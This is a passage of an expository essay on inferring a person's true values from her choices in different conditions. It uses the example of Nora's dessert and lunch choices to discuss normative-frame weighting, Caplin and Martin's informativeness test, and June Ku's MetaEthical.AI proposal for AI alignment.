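Suppose we are sure that Nora's choices reveal her values in one of her conditions, but we don't know which. Naik and Reck call this condition the *normative frame* and treat the problem as a decision under uncertainty. They give each frame *f* a weight ψ(*f*) and judge an option *x* by its weighted average value,

*w*(*x*) = Σ ψ(*f*) *u*(*x*, *f*),

where *u*(*x*, *f*) is how much she values *x*, judging by her choices in frame *f*. If we can't settle on weights, they suggest judging each option by the least favourable weights we find plausible. If every weighting is plausible, this means judging each option by its value in its worst frame.

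Here is an example with made-up values for Nora, in which we give her unhurried choices a weight of 70%.

| Dessert | Value when unhurried | Value when rushed | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Cake | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Yoghurt | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

Fruit has the highest weighted average, but yoghurt has the best worst case. Nora wouldn't choose yoghurt from this menu in either condition, so an assistant that ordered it would avoid a serious mistake but could be certain it wasn't bringing her favourite. If we thought the right weight was between 60% and 80%, yoghurt would still have the best worst case, because fruit scores only 6.8 at 60%.

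These rules rank every pair of options, so they avoid the gaps that unanimity leaves. But they require us to compare the strength of preferences across conditions, and choices don't reveal how those strengths compare. If we doubled all the values in the "rushed" column, Nora would make exactly the same choices, even among gambles. Yet with the same 70% weight, fruit would score 8.2, cake 8.2 and yoghurt 9.1, so the recommendation would change from fruit to yoghurt.

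Naik and Reck compare this to the old problem of weighing one person's happiness against another's. They suggest measuring values in money, which works if we can find a starting situation in which Nora is equally well off in both frames and an extra pound is worth the same to her in each. They don't claim to solve the problem in general. Hurry might make money matter less to Nora or make everything matter more, and her choices would look the same either way.

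We also need a way to choose the weights. Naik and Reck say the weights can be treated as probabilities or as philosophical judgements. They would be unusual probabilities, because we could know everything Nora would choose in both frames without learning which frame is normative. And if different conditions suit different decisions, no single frame is normative for all of them. Nora might choose desserts best when calm, and judge a stranger on a dark street best when a little afraid.

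Sometimes a policy does well however we assign the weights. Naik and Reck consider the disputed cost of changing a default. If the cost isn't real, an employer could set a terrible default to push people into making an active choice. If the cost is real, everyone who escapes the terrible default bears it. Setting the default to what people would choose for themselves works well on either view, so the employer wouldn't need to settle whether the cost is real. It would still have to know what people would actively choose and treat that choice as correct.

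Equal weights can also be enough. Suppose that each day Nora gives extra importance to that day's pleasures. If we give her preferences on each day of the week the same weight, the extra importance spreads evenly over the week and cancels out. We get the plan she would have made the week before, when none of the days was "today". Economists often use that plan as the standard because they regard impatience as a bias. Naik and Reck show that equal weights lead to the same plan without calling anything a bias. The result requires Nora to be equally impatient throughout. If she is impatient only when she is young, we have to decide how much her younger self's impatience counts.

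### Ranking conditions by how informed the choices are

We might instead look for evidence in the choices themselves that one condition is better than another. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) shows how to do this without assuming anything about which options a person likes.

In one hypothetical example, a company offers its employees two health plans. The Value plan costs less, and the Premium plan sometimes gives better access to doctors. The company can describe the plans in its usual way or in plain language.

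| Description | Choose Value when access to doctors is the same | Choose Value when Premium has better access |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 80% | 20% |
| Plain language | 90% | 70% |

With the usual description, most employees switch to Premium when it has better access to doctors, so they seem to care about access. With the plain-language description, most of them don't switch, so someone who thought the Value plan was always the better deal would prefer that description.

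Caplin and Martin show that the usual description is better for any preferences that could explain these choices. Suppose we take the choices people make with the usual description and randomly change 19 out of every 30 Premium choices to Value, and 1 out of every 30 Value choices to Premium, without looking at which plan has the better access. This gives exactly the percentages in the plain-language row. The plain-language choices are therefore no better than the usual ones with random errors added, and random errors can't help people who were already making the best use of what they knew.

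This method can't rank every pair of frames. For example, one description might help people notice the doctors while another helps them notice the price. Caplin and Martin estimate that, for this choice of health plans, about half of all possible data sets fit their model, and that one description is reliably better in about two thirds of those. Their more general test can sometimes rank two frames even when neither is more informative in every respect.

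We could use the same method on Nora's lunches. Suppose that when she has time, she takes cake on 80% of the days when it is fresh and 20% of the days when it is stale. When she is rushed, the figures are 60% and 50%. We can again reproduce the rushed figures by adding random errors to her unhurried choices, so we can conclude that her unhurried choices are better informed without deciding whether cake is better than fruit. If the only case for idealising is that people should understand their options, as Sobel's reply to Enoch suggests, we can use this method to check which condition meets that standard.

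Caplin and Martin assume that people value each outcome the same way in every frame, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and choose what they expect to be best. The last assumption rules out the sign flip. If employees chose the plan they expected to like least, better information would help them choose badly, and the plain-language description would be better for them.

The assumption of fixed values matters more for Nora. Perhaps she ignores freshness at rushed lunches because she is hungry and, for the moment, doesn't mind stale cake. She would then know as much as she does at leisure but care about different things. With a causal model, we could check whether she had noticed that the cake was stale. If she hadn't, we would have good evidence that hurry had left her less informed. If she had noticed and taken it anyway, we couldn't use this method to say which lunch was better.

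### Following the person's own standards

People have views about how they should make decisions, as well as about what to choose. Nora might think she should ignore cravings, or that she should care more about her health. MetaEthical.AI, the project June Ku introduced in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, uses views like these to work out what a person values. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it.

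The AI starts by finding the *decision algorithm* that a brain implements, a description of the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure. Translating the state of Nora's brain into beliefs and preferences and then running the algorithm must give the same decision as letting the brain run and then translating the result. Many algorithms might pass this test, so Ku also prefers one that summarises the brain's behaviour compactly and satisfies a principle of *charity*, which means interpreting Nora as having coherent beliefs and acting sensibly on her preferences, as far as the other requirements allow.

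Charity is a normative assumption, similar to the assumption that people are nearly rational. It counts against the sign flip, because Nora would not be acting sensibly if she pursued the opposite of her goals. But it doesn't clearly exclude the greedy pair, in which she wants whatever she does, because that description is compact and makes her perfectly rational. To exclude it, we have to rely on how well it matches her brain, but researchers who allow flexible enough translations can match almost any algorithm to a network.

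The algorithm also includes what Ku calls *higher-order* preferences, which concern what to value and how to decide. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, explains how the AI uses them. It simulates every possible continuation of Nora, meaning every way her life and thinking could develop from now on. It then combines the values of all these future Noras, much as an election combines the views of voters. A continuation counts for more if

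- it better satisfies her own higher-order standards, which Ku calls *optimality*
- her values have changed only because she was applying those standards, which Ku calls *agential identity*
- it is more likely to happen.

Ku first tried to extract people's standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think brains are too messy for this. Simulating continuations avoids that problem, but after enough simulated years, Nora might have become somebody else. Agential identity is meant to give such a continuation less weight.

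To see how the weights matter, suppose there are only three continuations and we multiply the three scores together. The numbers and the multiplication are just for illustration.

| Continuation | What she ends up valuing more | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads about nutrition | Fruit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.216 |
| Joins a baking club | Cake | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.224 |
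| A cake company brainwashes her | Cake | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The brainwashing hardly counts, as we would hope, and cake wins narrowly because of the baking club. But perhaps Nora came to value cake at the club only because she associates it with her new friends. If we lower the club's agential identity from 0.8 to 0.6, the club's weight falls to 0.168 and fruit wins. The result also depends on the likelihoods, so if the club closed and Nora became less likely to join one, we would conclude that she valued fruit more, although nothing about her had changed.

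A commenter on Ku's outline asked how to tell whether a change in values is a distortion, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a distortion is any change in a person's values that doesn't come from satisfying their higher-order standards. Ku expects noise, biases and mere associations to fit this definition, but they aren't part of it. The commenter also thought it strange to remove distortions to find someone's own values, because much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku replied that the standards differ from person to person, so people who follow them needn't end up alike.

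This answer has an advantage over a list of biases that someone else has drawn up. If Nora thinks friendship is a good reason to value something, her change of heart at the baking club isn't a distortion for her, even if it would be for someone with stricter standards. The commenter then asked whether the standards themselves might be distorted. Ku said we can evaluate a standard, but only by using the person's other standards or by applying the standard to itself. Ku compares a standard that loses out to a reason that other reasons have overruled, rather than to a distortion.

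Ku's rule relies on the normative assumption that a person's views about how to decide have authority over their other desires. Many people would accept this for some of those views but not all. For example, someone might have strict standards about food because of years of criticism at home, and enjoy eating only when they forget those standards. Under Ku's rule, the enjoyment would count as a lapse unless the strictness violated another of the person's standards.

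Ku also has to combine the values of continuations that disagree, which raises the same difficulty as Naik and Reck's weights. Another commenter pointed out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to extend the rankings to gambles. The same commenter noted that the compromise can change if we redescribe the outcomes, for example by counting two kinds of cake as one. Ku's first version assumes that somebody has already supplied the right description of the world.

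Nobody can run the full program, because it needs far more computing power than could ever exist. Ku wrote it as a precise definition that an AI could try to approximate, and hoped others could replace the parts they disagreed with. Because the definition is precise, its assumptions are easier to find than those of most philosophical theories of ideal conditions.

A more basic difficulty is that people's standards also change with their conditions. Suppose Nora's friends admire people who never change their minds, and she comes to believe that a good person sticks to her views. That belief is now one of her higher-order standards, so the continuations that best satisfy it are those in which her values stay the same. If she had moved to a city where people admired open-mindedness, she might have had the opposite standard, and the same program would have favoured the continuations in which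 she had reconsidered everything.

Under Ku's definition, we can call the influence of Nora's friends a distortion if Nora has a deeper standard against adopting beliefs to please people. But she may have no such standard, or have it only when she is away from her friends. The simulations also have to start with Nora in some state, and Ku acknowledges that any circumstances we simulate will have their own influence. If we start with Nora as she is this afternoon, the result may depend on who she had lunch with. We could start with Nora in many different moods and with different friends, but we would then have to decide how much each starting point should count.
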